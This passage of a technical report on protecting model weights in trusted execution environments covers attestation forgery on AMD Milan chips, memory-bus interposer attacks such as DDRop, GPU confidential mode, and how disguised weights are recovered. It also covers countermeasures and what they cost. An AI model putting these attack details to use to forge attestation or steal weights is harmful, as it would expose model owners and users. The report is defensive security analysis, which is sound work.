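- MilanLaunchy runs the attacker's code on the security processor, using a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. By itself it yields only the keys for the oldest firmware.
- BadFuse then extracts the root secret. AMD had blocked software from reading the place where the chip stores the secret, but not from writing to it, and the researchers found two ways to exploit this.

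A host with the root secret can sign a valid report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released. Earlier researchers had extracted the same secret by disturbing the chip's power supply, which requires opening the machine. Shen and Qin needed only software, and they have published their code.

AMD's security brief *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware from a 2021 release onwards. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD in April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy.

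AMD's reply is right about a machine that keeps its newer firmware, but it does not address the problem for an owner who distrusts the host, because the host chooses the firmware. Shen and Qin point out that Milan chips cannot refuse an old version, because their start-up code is permanent and does not check for downgrades. The versioned keys were supposed to make such a downgrade harmless, but BadFuse removes that safeguard.

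Shen and Qin found that Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips check the decrypted firmware in a way that blocks MilanLaunchy. They demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan. An owner who sends secrets to SEV-SNP machines should ask for Zen 4 or Zen 5 chips and refuse reports from Milan chips. Refusing them works because AMD issues certificates for individual chips, so a forged report still identifies the Milan chip whose secret the attacker extracted.

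### Physical attacks on the memory connection

The memory modules sit outside the processor, so someone who opens the server can put an interposer between the modules and the processor. In October 2025, researchers did this in an attack called TEE.fail, using equipment they said cost under $1,000. The interposer recorded encrypted traffic without changing it. SEV-SNP and TDX encrypt the same value at the same address the same way each time, so the researchers could learn secrets by watching when the encrypted data changed.

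Earlier attacks of this kind, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with DDR4 memory. According to the TEE.fail researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, their attack works on DDR5, the type that current servers use, and so affects TDX and SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding. On TDX, they extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, which lets an attacker pass off another computer as a genuine TDX machine. The researchers also undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies on a confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor.

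*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack in which an interposer interferes with memory traffic as well as observing the system's response. The interposer drops selected writes to memory, and the processor does not detect this and goes on using the old data. Memory encryption does not prevent the attack because the old data still decrypts correctly. The chip makers chose a form of encryption that does not check whether data is current in order to support large workloads.

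On Intel TDX, the researchers used DDRop to read and write any address in the machine's memory. In TDX's default mode, they could switch on debugging for someone else's virtual machine, and about half of their attempts succeeded. They then copied its unencrypted memory and restored its original state, so the virtual machine kept running with an unchanged attestation status. They could also give their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one.

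TDX's stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, would stop the tampering with other people's machines, but it would not stop an attacker from forging the measurement of a machine they started themselves. It would therefore give little protection to an owner who sends a key after attestation, because the attacker could collect the key with that machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on SEV-SNP, but they claim forged attestation only for TDX.

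The parts for one DDRop device cost $159, excluding development and assembly. Someone can install it in minutes, and after that the attacker works entirely in software. TEE.fail's equipment was easier to notice because it was bulky and had to slow the memory down, whereas DDRop runs at the memory's full speed. The researchers have also published the designs, so an attacker does not have to repeat their work.

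### Whether physical access should count

Intel and AMD both placed TEE.fail outside their threat models, as they had done with earlier physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fixes for this reason.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has several ways to reach its own hardware. A technician or contractor with access to the racks could install the device. Someone could plant it, or swap in a modified memory module, while the server was in transit or before it went into service. Law enforcement could also compel a provider to grant access.

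Vendors can fairly exclude physical attacks from what they promise if they state this in their technical documents. But the exclusion covers attacks by the host, which many customers buy a TEE to keep out. DDRop also weakens the practical case for the exclusion, because the attack costs $159, which is very little compared with the millions of dollars it can take to train a model's weights. The owner's remaining protection is the difficulty of reaching the machine unnoticed. That depends on guards, background checks and access records, which cloud companies already relied on before TEEs.

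AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack on the security processor that requires physical access. AMD classed the attack as outside its threat model but still released firmware updates as an extra layer of defence, and these were enough to fix it. A firmware update is unlikely to stop DDRop, because making the processor check that its memory is current would probably require new hardware.

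When the car-repair company accepted the risk of a lone technician at its cloud provider, installing a device took more effort. The company might now ask how the provider controls access to the racks. The insurer that wants the model in its own building is a greater worry, because a cost of $159 will not deter it.

### Reading a security bulletin against an attestation policy

An owner's attestation policy (the conditions for releasing a key) should require a recent enough patch level as well as the right measurement. The owner has to raise the required level whenever the chip maker fixes a flaw.

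On AMD machines, the patch level consists of separate version numbers for the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the microcode. AMD's security bulletins give the minimum that shows a fix is in place. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the bulletin for Fabricked, lists these values for server processors:

| Processor series | Minimum SEV firmware version in the report | Date AMD released the fix |
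|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 0x1D, plus mitigation bit 4 | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 0x1C | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 0x5 | 26 November 2025 |

The prefix 0x marks a number in base 16, so 0x1D is 29 and 0x1C is 28. Suppose the car-repair company rents machines with EPYC 9004 processors and its policy accepts SEV firmware from version 27 upwards. It could work through the bulletin as follows:

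1. **Check whether the flaw affects its chips.** The summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", so the company might stop reading there. The table, however, gives fixes for all four series, including its own.
2. **Check what the attacker needs.** The bulletin describes a local attacker with administrator privileges. On an ordinary server that would be reassuring, since such an attacker already controls the machine. For an enclave, it describes the host.
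3. **Work out what the attacker gains.** AMD scored the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and rated its direct effect on confidentiality as none, because the flaw affects the integrity of the memory protections. But Tom's Hardware reported that a malicious host could use it to read a virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. A company that looked only for confidentiality flaws would have missed it.
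4. **Raise the minimum.** The company changes its policy from 27 to 28 for EPYC 9004. Its broker then refuses keys to machines that have not received the update.
5. **Ask running machines to attest again.** A virtual machine that received the key before the change still has it, so the company has to restart its workloads on updated machines and replace any key that an attacker might have taken.

Each processor series has its own version numbers. If the company used 28 as the minimum for every series, it would reject EPYC 9005 machines that had the fix. If it used 5, it would accept EPYC 9004 machines that were many versions out of date.

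The release dates record when AMD gave the fix to server makers, and a cloud company may install it much later. The attestation report is better evidence because it shows what a particular machine is running.

AMD published the bulletin on 14 April 2026, four months after it released the fix for EPYC 9004. An owner who waited for the bulletin before requiring the fix would have accepted vulnerable machines throughout that time. A stricter policy would require the newest version that the cloud company has installed across its machines, without waiting to learn what the update fixes. The broker will then sometimes refuse a machine that is only late with an unimportant update, and the service may stop until the owner finds another machine.

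A policy that compares only version numbers can accept a machine without a fix, because some fixes do not change the version number an owner would expect. In the August 2026 bulletin on the security processor, AMD notes that the Milan update left the boot loader's version unchanged. The owner has to check a separate bit in the attestation report's platform information instead. For an earlier microcode flaw, AMD had to update the SEV firmware on some machines before their reports could show the fix.

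A minimum version does not protect against an attacker who can forge the version. A host that has extracted a Milan chip's root secret can sign a report that lists version 29 while running anything it likes, so the EPYC 7003 row in the table above is less useful than it looks. But the published attack on Mior forges the measurement and does not compromise the signing key, so once AMD's fix is in place, a minimum version should keep out hosts that have not installed it.

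Until then, the owner has to decide whether to keep releasing keys. The car-repair company could reasonably continue, since to use Mior its cloud provider would have to tamper with the BIOS of its own servers, all to steal a repair-cost model. The owner of a leading language model has a much stronger reason to withhold the key from affected machines until the update arrives.

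## Running the model on a graphics processor

Most of the computation for large models runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which multiply big tables of numbers far faster than a server's main processor. An ordinary GPU is outside the enclave, so a host that controls it can read whatever the enclave sends it, including the model's weights. To use a GPU, the model's owner can either extend the protected area to one with its own confidential mode, or keep part of the model in the main processor's TEE and do the rest of the work on an unprotected GPU.

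### The whole model in protected hardware

Nvidia introduced its confidential mode with the Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. It works only together with a confidential virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the two connect on an H100. For an owner who delivers weights by key release, the sequence is roughly this:

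1. The host starts the confidential virtual machine and assigns a GPU to it. The owner checks the virtual machine's attestation report.
2. The GPU starts firmware signed by Nvidia. It then agrees on a secret with Nvidia's driver inside the virtual machine, and both sides use the secret to derive the keys that protect the traffic between them.
3. The GPU blocks the host from most of its control registers and from a protected region of its memory.
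4. Software in the virtual machine requests a second attestation report, from the GPU. It compares the GPU's firmware and configuration with reference values from Nvidia and checks that Nvidia has not revoked the certificates.
5. If both reports are in order, the owner releases the key. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, which fetches them through ordinary memory and decrypts them in its protected region.

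The virtual machine checks the GPU, so the owner has to make sure that the measured software performs this check before it requests the key. TEE.fail showed that a host that can forge the virtual machine's report can also defeat the GPU check.

The weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the model runs. That memory is in the same package as the chip, so the host cannot insert an interposer as it can with the main processor's memory. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package from their analysis because these are difficult and would probably destroy the chip. But the weights and their key first pass through the virtual machine, whose memory is in ordinary modules. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also gets past the GPU's protection, so the owner still needs a strict policy on the main processor's patch level.

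A model too large for one GPU has to be split across several. On Hopper machines, Nvidia encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPUs but, for speed, not between one GPU and another. A host that can tap the connections between GPUs could read the intermediate results of the calculation. Nvidia added encryption between GPUs in the next generation, Blackwell, so an owner who has to split a model should ask for Blackwell.

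### What independent researchers could check

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested a single H100 in an AMD server. They found six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU, and intercepted the traffic to see what a host could learn.

Some information still reaches the host. Nvidia encrypts the contents of the driver's commands but not their headers, so the host can see when the virtual machine issues commands and might be able to repeat or reorder them. Larger transfers over one route take measurably longer, which gives some indication of their size. The host can also read the commands that wipe GPU memory, although it cannot alter them without being detected. None of these leaks exposed weights, but the researchers warn that the leaks could help a host infer what the GPU is computing. This matters most to an owner whose architecture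 or method is secret.

The route that carries the weights was the hardest to examine because it is handled by closed-source parts of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs. Gu and colleagues could see CUDA collecting encryption keys, but could only infer that it encrypts the weights with them.

A later performance study, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), supports that reasoning. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to a virtual machine and recorded the encryption library decrypting 8.44 gibibytes during the copy. This is good evidence that CUDA encrypts large copies from the GPU, but it does not show that CUDA protects everything else it sends, such as the settings for each calculation.

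Nvidia's documentation leaves other gaps. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the H100's control register space reads as zero to the host, but 1,042 fields return nonzero values, and no public document explains all of them. Nvidia's sources are also inconsistent about which component inside the GPU produces the attestation report. Gu and colleagues, who reported their findings to Nvidia, did not break the confidential mode, but an owner who relies on it is trusting a large body of closed firmware and software that outsiders have only partly checked.

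### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, measured the protection's performance overhead on a server with Intel TDX and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each workload on the same machine with and without the protection, so the differences come from the protection.

| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, software as released | 1 | 34% to 39% less output |
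| Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 | About 1% less output in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | About 3% less output |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% less output |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 8 | 13% more time, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

Whether confidential mode reduces a GPU's output by 3% or 35% depends mostly on the software. A 3% loss is barely noticeable, but with a 35% loss the owner needs about 54% more GPUs for the same work. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it travels over an encrypted channel. In one test, generating the next token for a batch of requests took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. Each round needed about 185 commands, so the extra time per command added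 up to about 2.2 milliseconds, nearly the whole difference. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands so that a single command makes the GPU replay them all.

The other avoidable delay occurs when the GPU waits for tokens to be copied. Software for running language models normally copies each finished token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. The widely used programs did not yet include this change by default, so an owner who installs one unmodified should expect the slower speed.

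The modified software ran a model nine times larger than the unmodified software did, and a fixed delay adds proportionally less time when each step takes longer. Comparing the two single-GPU rows therefore overstates the benefit of the modification, but based on the time per token, the modification still appears to explain most of the improvement.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs slows those connections by roughly 10% to 18%, and software cannot remove this slowdown. The GPUs wait on this traffic much more when reading a prompt than when generating the answer, so protection slows requests with short answers more. Using fewer GPUs reduces the slowdown. With MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs produced 94% as much output as eight, and protection slowed them half as much.

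Loading the weights is also slower. The encrypted link to the GPU carried 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with about 52 without encryption. A 100-gigabyte model would take 10 to 30 seconds to load instead of 2, which hardly matters for a service that runs for weeks. Splitting a model across several servers is harder because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown from the indirect route or test the security of the protection.

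### Keeping only part of the model protected

Many machines have no GPU with a confidential mode. Mature support is largely limited to recent Nvidia server chips, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports that developers increasingly want to run models on devices outside their control. A customer's phone or laptop may have a TEE in its main processor, but running a whole model there can take up to 50 times as long, according to an estimate cited in *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023).

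Designers therefore tried to protect only the parts that seemed most revealing. Some kept the first layers in the TEE, while others kept the last layers, a few middle layers, or the 1% of weights with the largest values. Others kept only the operations that need little computation in the TEE and disguised the weights before sending them to the GPU. All of these designs assume that the exposed part is of little use to a thief.

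Zhang and colleagues tested one design of each kind and found that this assumption fails when the owner started from a public model. Most companies take a freely available model and train it further on their own data, which changes the weights only somewhat. A thief can take the same public model, use it to fill in whatever the TEE hides, and improve the copy using a limited number of the protected model's answers.

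On one image-recognition task, an attacker who saw only the model's answers built a copy that was right 15% of the time. Copies made from models partly protected by the five designs were right 70% to 79% of the time, and the original model would have been right 82% of the time. Across twelve combinations of model and task, copies made from partly protected models were on average 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as copies made from answers alone. A copy made with all the weights would have been 4.3 times as accurate.

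Protecting more of the model helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no rule for how much is enough. For one model, an owner protecting the last layers had to protect all of the computation on two of the tasks, but only 39% of it on the other two. The owner would have to find the right amount by attacking each new model, which defeats much of the purpose of a defence meant to save computation.

"No Privacy Left Outside" attributes the leaks in earlier designs to dividing the model between the TEE and the GPU after training, when the private data has already influenced every weight, including the exposed ones. The paper's design, TEESlice, leaves the public model unchanged on the GPU and trains small additional pieces that stay in the TEE, so the exposed weights contain nothing private. It needs less than a tenth of the protected computation that the other designs would need for the same security.

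The TEESlice paper describes the method as matching the security of a fully protected model, which is a slight overstatement. Copies of models it protected were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies made from answers alone. In one case, a copy was 31% accurate instead of 15%, still far below the original's 93%. The tests used small image classifiers, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work for a large language model.

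### Disguising the weights

The designs that disguise weights have attracted the most research since then. Suppose the GPU has to multiply an input X by a table of weights W. The TEE could add a table of random numbers R to the weights and send the GPU W + R. The GPU would return X(W + R), and the TEE would subtract XR to get XW. This would hide the weights very well, but calculating XR takes the TEE as long as calculating XW would have, so using the GPU saves the TEE no work.

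Practical designs use disguises that take less computation and that the TEE can undo quickly. For example, the TEE can shuffle the columns of the table or multiply each column by a secret number. But multiplying a column keeps its weights in the same proportions. If a column contains the weights 1, 2 and 2, multiplying it by 3 gives 3, 6 and 6. The matching column of the public model might contain 1.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and these proportions are close enough to recognise. A thief can therefore match the columns and undo most of the disguise.

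Researchers who demonstrated this weakness in 2025 proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret column to every column. They argued that undoing it was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve efficiently. Liu and colleagues found that this argument was backwards. The researchers had written the disguise in the form of Learning with Errors, but proving it secure requires showing that anyone who could undo it could also solve Learning with Errors.

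Liu and colleagues also broke ArrowCloak in practice. Every column contains some of the same secret column, so a thief who has the whole table can estimate what the columns share and remove it. The attack put at least 99.92% of the columns back in the right order without querying the protected model. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. Mixing in 512 secret columns reduced the agreement on one model to 48%, but this made the TEE do more work, and the thief could still recover the order of the columns.

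Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, then showed that the problem affects the whole family of designs. They expressed the disguises in several prominent designs as combinations of four operations that need little computation, and broke the combination of all four. Their copies were 1.45 times as accurate as copies made from the model's answers alone, and an attacker with the real weights reached 1.46 times. These ratios are lower than those of Zhang and colleagues because, on these tasks, an attacker who started from the public model did fairly well even without the weights. The largest model Zhou, Li and colleagues tested has 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

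Zhou and colleagues propose a new disguise that mixes the columns and rows together. On average, it reduced the thief's copies to the level possible with the model's answers alone. However, they tested it only against their own attack, without adapting the attack to it, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack it was designed for, but failed against a different one about a year later.

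An owner who adapted a public model should therefore not rely on a disguise to protect it. None of these three studies tested a model that its owner had trained from scratch. A thief would have no public version to compare such a model with, but the disguises might still fail to protect it.

### Hiding the user's prompts from the model's owner

Some systems use similar techniques for the opposite purpose, to protect the user's conversation from the provider. One is Talaria, presented in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The provider keeps the weights on its own ordinary GPUs, and the user controls a confidential virtual machine in the provider's cloud. The virtual machine adds a random mask to the user's data, the GPU multiplies the masked data by the weights, and the virtual machine removes the mask from the result. The best attack that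 Huang and colleagues tried reconstructed more than 97.5% of the tokens without this protection and 1.34% on average with it.

Talaria would not help the car-repair company, because its weights would be unprotected on the cloud company's GPUs. The design suits a provider that owns both the model and the GPUs and whose customers do not want it to read their prompts. The provider must also keep the weights from those customers. The virtual machine handles the input and output of each multiplication, which could reveal the weights, so the provider restricts which software customers can run there and checks this by attestation.

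### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) address what they see as a weakness in confidential mode. Nvidia controls access to the GPU's memory but does not encrypt its contents, so someone who bypassed the controls, by probing the hardware or subverting the firmware, could read the weights. They also point out that the protection does not cover ordinary network connections between racks, and that one unprotected machine leaves a gap in the protection of its group.

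CloakLM is software that makes a stolen copy of the memory hard to interpret. Programs normally load a model's layers in order and store each one in a continuous block. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across the memory in 2-megabyte pieces, which it can rearrange while the model runs. It also fills the connection between the main processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

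In the researchers' tests, a thief with a copy of the GPU's memory could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of an ordinary model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, the thief could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes over the connection from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. The model ran at its normal speed as long as CloakLM rearranged the memory only about once every thousand steps. Loading took about a second longer per gigabyte.

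The pieces still contain readable weights, so the protection depends on how hard it is to put them in order. Jain and colleagues say their goal is to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. They did not physically probe a GPU's memory, the main threat they describe beyond what confidential mode covers, and they only simulated tapping the connection.

CloakLM assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy. A dishonest host could look up where each piece of the model is, so CloakLM does not protect an owner who distrusts the host. It might be worth adding for an owner who trusts the cloud company but worries about other customers or intruders in the data centre.

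The four approaches protect different things from different people:

| Approach | What it tries to hide | From whom | Who can still get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine and GPU | Weights, code and users' data | The host | A host that breaks the hardware protection |
| Partly protected model | Weights | The device's owner | Often the device's owner, if the model started from a public one |
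| Talaria | Prompts and answers | The model's provider | The provider, which owns them |
| CloakLM | The arrangement of the weights in GPU memory | Outsiders who copy the memory or tap the connection | The host |

### Models on other people's machines

Huang and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential virtual machines with GPUs. Jain and colleagues say most models still run without this protection because it adds a delay of roughly 10% to 20%. The measurements on Blackwell suggest that the delay is now much smaller for a well-configured service, so it is becoming a weaker reason to go without the protection.

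Model owners should check whose secrets a "confidential AI" service protects. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's system for WhatsApp protect users' requests from the company that runs the service. That company already has the weights, so the design does not need to hide them from it. An owner whose model runs on someone else's machine needs a promise specifically about the weights, with key-release conditions that cover the GPU as well as the virtual machine. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest allows for both.

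Secrecy matters most when a developer sends a valuable model to a customer's building. Google, for example, lets customers run Gemini on their own premises through Google Distributed Cloud. Nvidia's confidential mode makes the GPU hard to attack, but the customer can still attack the memory of the server that sends it data.

For the car-repair company, a rented confidential virtual machine with a single GPU is probably enough, since its model would fit on one GPU and there would be no traffic between GPUs to protect. In the insurer's building, a confidential GPU would not remove the risk of a physical attack on the server's memory. If the insurer only wants its photographs to stay in the building, the company could offer to install a simpler model there, whose loss it could tolerate, and keep the full version in the cloud.

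## Countermeasures and what they cost

After choosing where to run the model, its owner can still reduce what the host learns. No single measure addresses every leak, and the overhead ranges from almost nothing to a slowdown of tens of thousands of times. The measures with the least overhead change the owner's software, so they work on any processor.

### Changing the form of the code

The first step in protecting secret code is to compile it to native code before sending it. This removes the runtime, whose regular patterns revealed about half of an interpreted program on SGX and about three quarters on SEV-SNP. The owner has to compile on their own machines, because the host could observe a compiler inside the enclave as it read the bytecode.

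Berthilsson and Gehrmann agree that native code removes the leak of individual opcodes, but they point out that the owner gives up three advantages of WebAssembly:

- **Portability.** One WebAssembly file runs on any kind of processor, whereas native code needs a separate build for each. This matters little to someone who rents only Intel and AMD servers, since both run x86 code.
- **Fast start.** A service that runs for weeks hardly notices a slower start, but one that launches a new program for every request might.
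- **Sandboxing.** A WebAssembly runtime confines the program it runs. Users who relied on this to stop a secret program from leaking their data would need another sandbox.

Native code usually runs faster too, so for most owners this measure requires some development work but doesn't slow the program. The host can still observe which memory pages the program visits, its timing and its jumps.

Owners who need an interpreter could modify it. Berthilsson and Gehrmann suggest writing several handlers for each opcode and choosing among them at random, inserting instructions that do nothing, or shuffling the order of the handlers when building the runtime. They expect randomising the build to defeat their own matching method, but tested none of these ideas. They also warn that extra handlers are harder to maintain and might differ in new ways that the host can observe.

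Shuffling the runtime only once, at build time, is also weak because the host can usually read the runtime before the secret code arrives, so it could study the shuffled version as it would the public one. Puddu and colleagues needed about 60 hours of machine time to study a runtime, so a fresh build would delay such a host by days. Randomness that the enclave chooses each time it starts should delay the host longer, but nobody seems to have measured how much it helps.

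### Hiding execution on Intel SGX

A single instruction normally finishes too quickly for the host to interrupt it reliably, so single-stepping works only because the host can slow down the enclave's next instruction. Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues (2023), in *AEX-Notify*, a study by Intel and several universities, traced single-stepping to this delay and proposed a processor feature to remove it. An ordinary SGX enclave does not know that the host has interrupted it. With AEX-Notify, it does:

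1. The host interrupts the enclave and later resumes it. The processor starts a handler inside the enclave before the program continues.
2. The handler works out which pages of code and data the next instruction needs. This part runs in constant time, because the host can still single-step it.
3. The handler reads those pages repeatedly, so that the processor has them ready. If another interrupt arrives during this step, the handler starts again.
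4. About half the time, at random, the handler adds a short delay, which makes it harder for the host to tell how far the enclave has got.
5. The program continues, and its next instruction finishes too quickly for the host to hit reliably.

How much the handler slows a program depends on how often the host interrupts it. Vanoverloop, Sánchez and colleagues (*TLBlur*) measured the handler at 13,000 processor cycles per interrupt. If an honest host interrupted the enclave once every million cycles, the program would run about 1% slower.

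Intel's development kit includes the handler, but the owner has to opt in when creating the enclave. Fourth-generation and later Xeon processors support the feature. Vanoverloop and colleagues say that updates add it to all earlier Xeons with SGX, but *Obelix* says that some older processors do not get it. An owner who rents Microsoft's SGX machines, which use third-generation chips, should therefore check whether they support it.

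*AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) found that AEX-Notify protects much less when hyper-threading is on. Hyper-threading lets one processor core run two programs at once. A host can run its own program on the same core as the enclave and measure how much the two compete to tell whether an interrupt landed in the handler or in the protected program. In one test, about 45% of the interrupts that reached the protected program came after exactly one instruction.

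The researchers then recovered a six-letter secret from a program that compared it carelessly with each guess. The attack took eight hours and about 3.5 million interrupts, compared with less than a second and 73 interrupts without AEX-Notify. They also recovered a signing key by observing about 920,000 signatures over nearly six hours.

These attacks targeted known programs, and the methods cannot count instructions exactly in a single run. The attacks do not show that a host could reconstruct an unknown program. But a service that answers thousands of requests with the same weights gives the host many runs to average, so its owner should insist that hyper-threading be off. The attestation report shows the setting, and the host cannot change it without restarting the machine. Turning hyper-threading off also slows the provider's other work on that machine, because the setting applies to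 the whole machine.

### Hiding page visits on Intel SGX

AEX-Notify does not hide which memory pages a program visits. Vanoverloop and colleagues repeated a well-known attack on a JPEG decoder with AEX-Notify on, and they could still reconstruct recognisable pictures from the pages the decoder visited.

Their remedy, TLBlur, uses the processor's store of recent page lookups. The host cannot see repeat visits to pages in this store, but every interrupt empties it. TLBlur fills it again:

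1. The compiler adds instructions that make the program record each page it uses, apart from the stack, which AEX-Notify already covers.
2. After an interrupt, AEX-Notify starts a handler, which sorts the record in constant time and picks out the most recently used pages. The developer sets how many.
3. The handler loads all those pages into the store, in an order that does not depend on when the program used them.
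4. The program continues, and the host sees a visit only when the program needs a page outside this set.

With 30 pages in the set, the JPEG program revealed only how many 8-by-8 blocks the image contained. A 1,600-by-1,000-pixel image has 25,000 blocks, which can be arranged in 24 different shapes, so the host could not be sure of the image's dimensions.

Recording the pages made programs 2.24 times slower on average, with a range of 1 to 5 times. Vanoverloop and colleagues estimate a slowdown of 2.8 times when they include the time spent handling interrupts. The prototype supports only single-threaded programs and does not support the vector instructions that fast neural-network code uses. The processor's store held about 2,000 pages, or 8 megabytes, on the chip they used, and a large model would need far more.

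TLBlur therefore suits a small piece of sensitive code better than a whole model. It might also hide which handler an interpreter is using if all the handlers' pages fit in the set, but the study did not test an interpreter.

Earlier SGX tools tried to detect an attack and stop the enclave. Vanoverloop and colleagues list three, T-SGX, Deja-Vu and Varys, which slowed programs by 1% to 90%. Such tools raise false alarms and can miss quieter attacks. T-SGX and Deja-Vu also depend on a processor feature that Intel has deprecated.

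### Protecting a confidential virtual machine

AEX-Notify and TLBlur work only on SGX, because current confidential virtual machines are not notified when the host interrupts them. On TDX, Intel's own module, which sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, provides the defence by letting the virtual machine run a random number of further instructions after each interrupt.

*SEV-Step* (2023), which introduced the single-stepping tool for AMD, describes a second rule. The module limits how many page faults can occur without the virtual machine making progress, and it does not resume the machine until the hypervisor has repaired the page tables. This stops a host from repeating one instruction indefinitely to amplify a faint signal.

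The paper calls Intel's approach for TDX more principled than AEX-Notify, which has to work around the limits of SGX. But Intel's approach has held up worse. Researchers single-stepped TDX in 2024 and did so again after Intel strengthened the defence. Dutly and colleagues report that the 2024 team thought a copy of AEX-Notify might protect TDX better. Vanoverloop and colleagues add that a hypervisor can still track page visits by misusing a TDX memory-management function.

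The TDX defence needs no changes to the owner's program. The owner should require module version 1.5.06 or later, but assume that a determined host can still bypass the defence.

AMD has no equivalent, and *SEV-Step* explains why: SEV has no trusted layer between the hypervisor and the virtual machine that could do this work. An AMD customer who wants to hide execution has to do it in software. *Obelix* is the most thorough attempt, because it tries to hide the code as well as the data:

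1. The developer marks the functions to protect.
2. The compiler cuts them into blocks of equal size and gives every block the same kinds of instruction in the same order, adding dummy instructions where necessary.
3. When the program runs, a controller reads every block and keeps only the one it needs, so the host sees the same sweep each time.
4. The controller copies the block to a work area and runs it. Whenever the block reaches a memory access, a second controller sweeps through all the function's data in the same way, even if the block needs none.
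5. The next block runs at a different address, so that repeated blocks do not show up as repeated ciphertext.

To decide which instructions look alike, the researchers single-stepped each one a million times. They could not distinguish a multiplication from an instruction that copies a value, but they could distinguish divisions, so they put those in a separate class. An older tool, Obfuscuro, made its blocks equal in bytes but not in number of instructions, and the researchers showed that an attacker could tell the blocks apart by single-stepping.

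The protection is extremely slow. With all its defences on, *Obelix* produced these times on an AMD server:

| Task | Normal time | Time with Obelix | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small matrix multiplication | 0.053 microseconds | 38 microseconds | 708 times |
| AES encryption | 0.134 microseconds | 217 microseconds | 1,607 times |
| ChaCha20 encryption | 0.455 microseconds | 1.9 milliseconds | 4,403 times |
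| RSA operation | 1.06 milliseconds | 83 seconds | 78,750 times |

The slowdown grows with the size of the program and its data, because every step goes through all of both. The researchers recommend the tool for code that runs only occasionally, such as a licence check. Their prototype cannot protect a function that calls another library, and it excludes vector instructions, which rules out a neural network of any size. The host can still see how long the function takes.

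### Making the model's code take one path

Weights leak from enclaves for a different reason, and the remedy adds less overhead. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an activation function. Many of these functions, including sigmoid and tanh, use the exponential function, which common software libraries compute using different code paths for very large, very small and ordinary totals.

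A host that sees which path the program takes learns roughly how large the total is. Spielman and colleagues chose inputs that brought the total to the boundary between two paths, which let them calculate the weights. They needed about 20 queries per first-layer weight to reach an average error below 1%.

The remedy is a constant-time version of the function. ReLU, a simple activation function, returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without compiler optimisation, one library's ReLU jumped to different instructions depending on the input's sign. With optimisation, the same source code compiled to a version that compares the input with zero and then uses a conditional move, an instruction that picks one of the two values without a jump.

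Spielman and colleagues checked how several libraries behave. "Leaks" means that the path or the memory access depended on the input:

| Library | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, no optimisation | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, optimised for size | Safe | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
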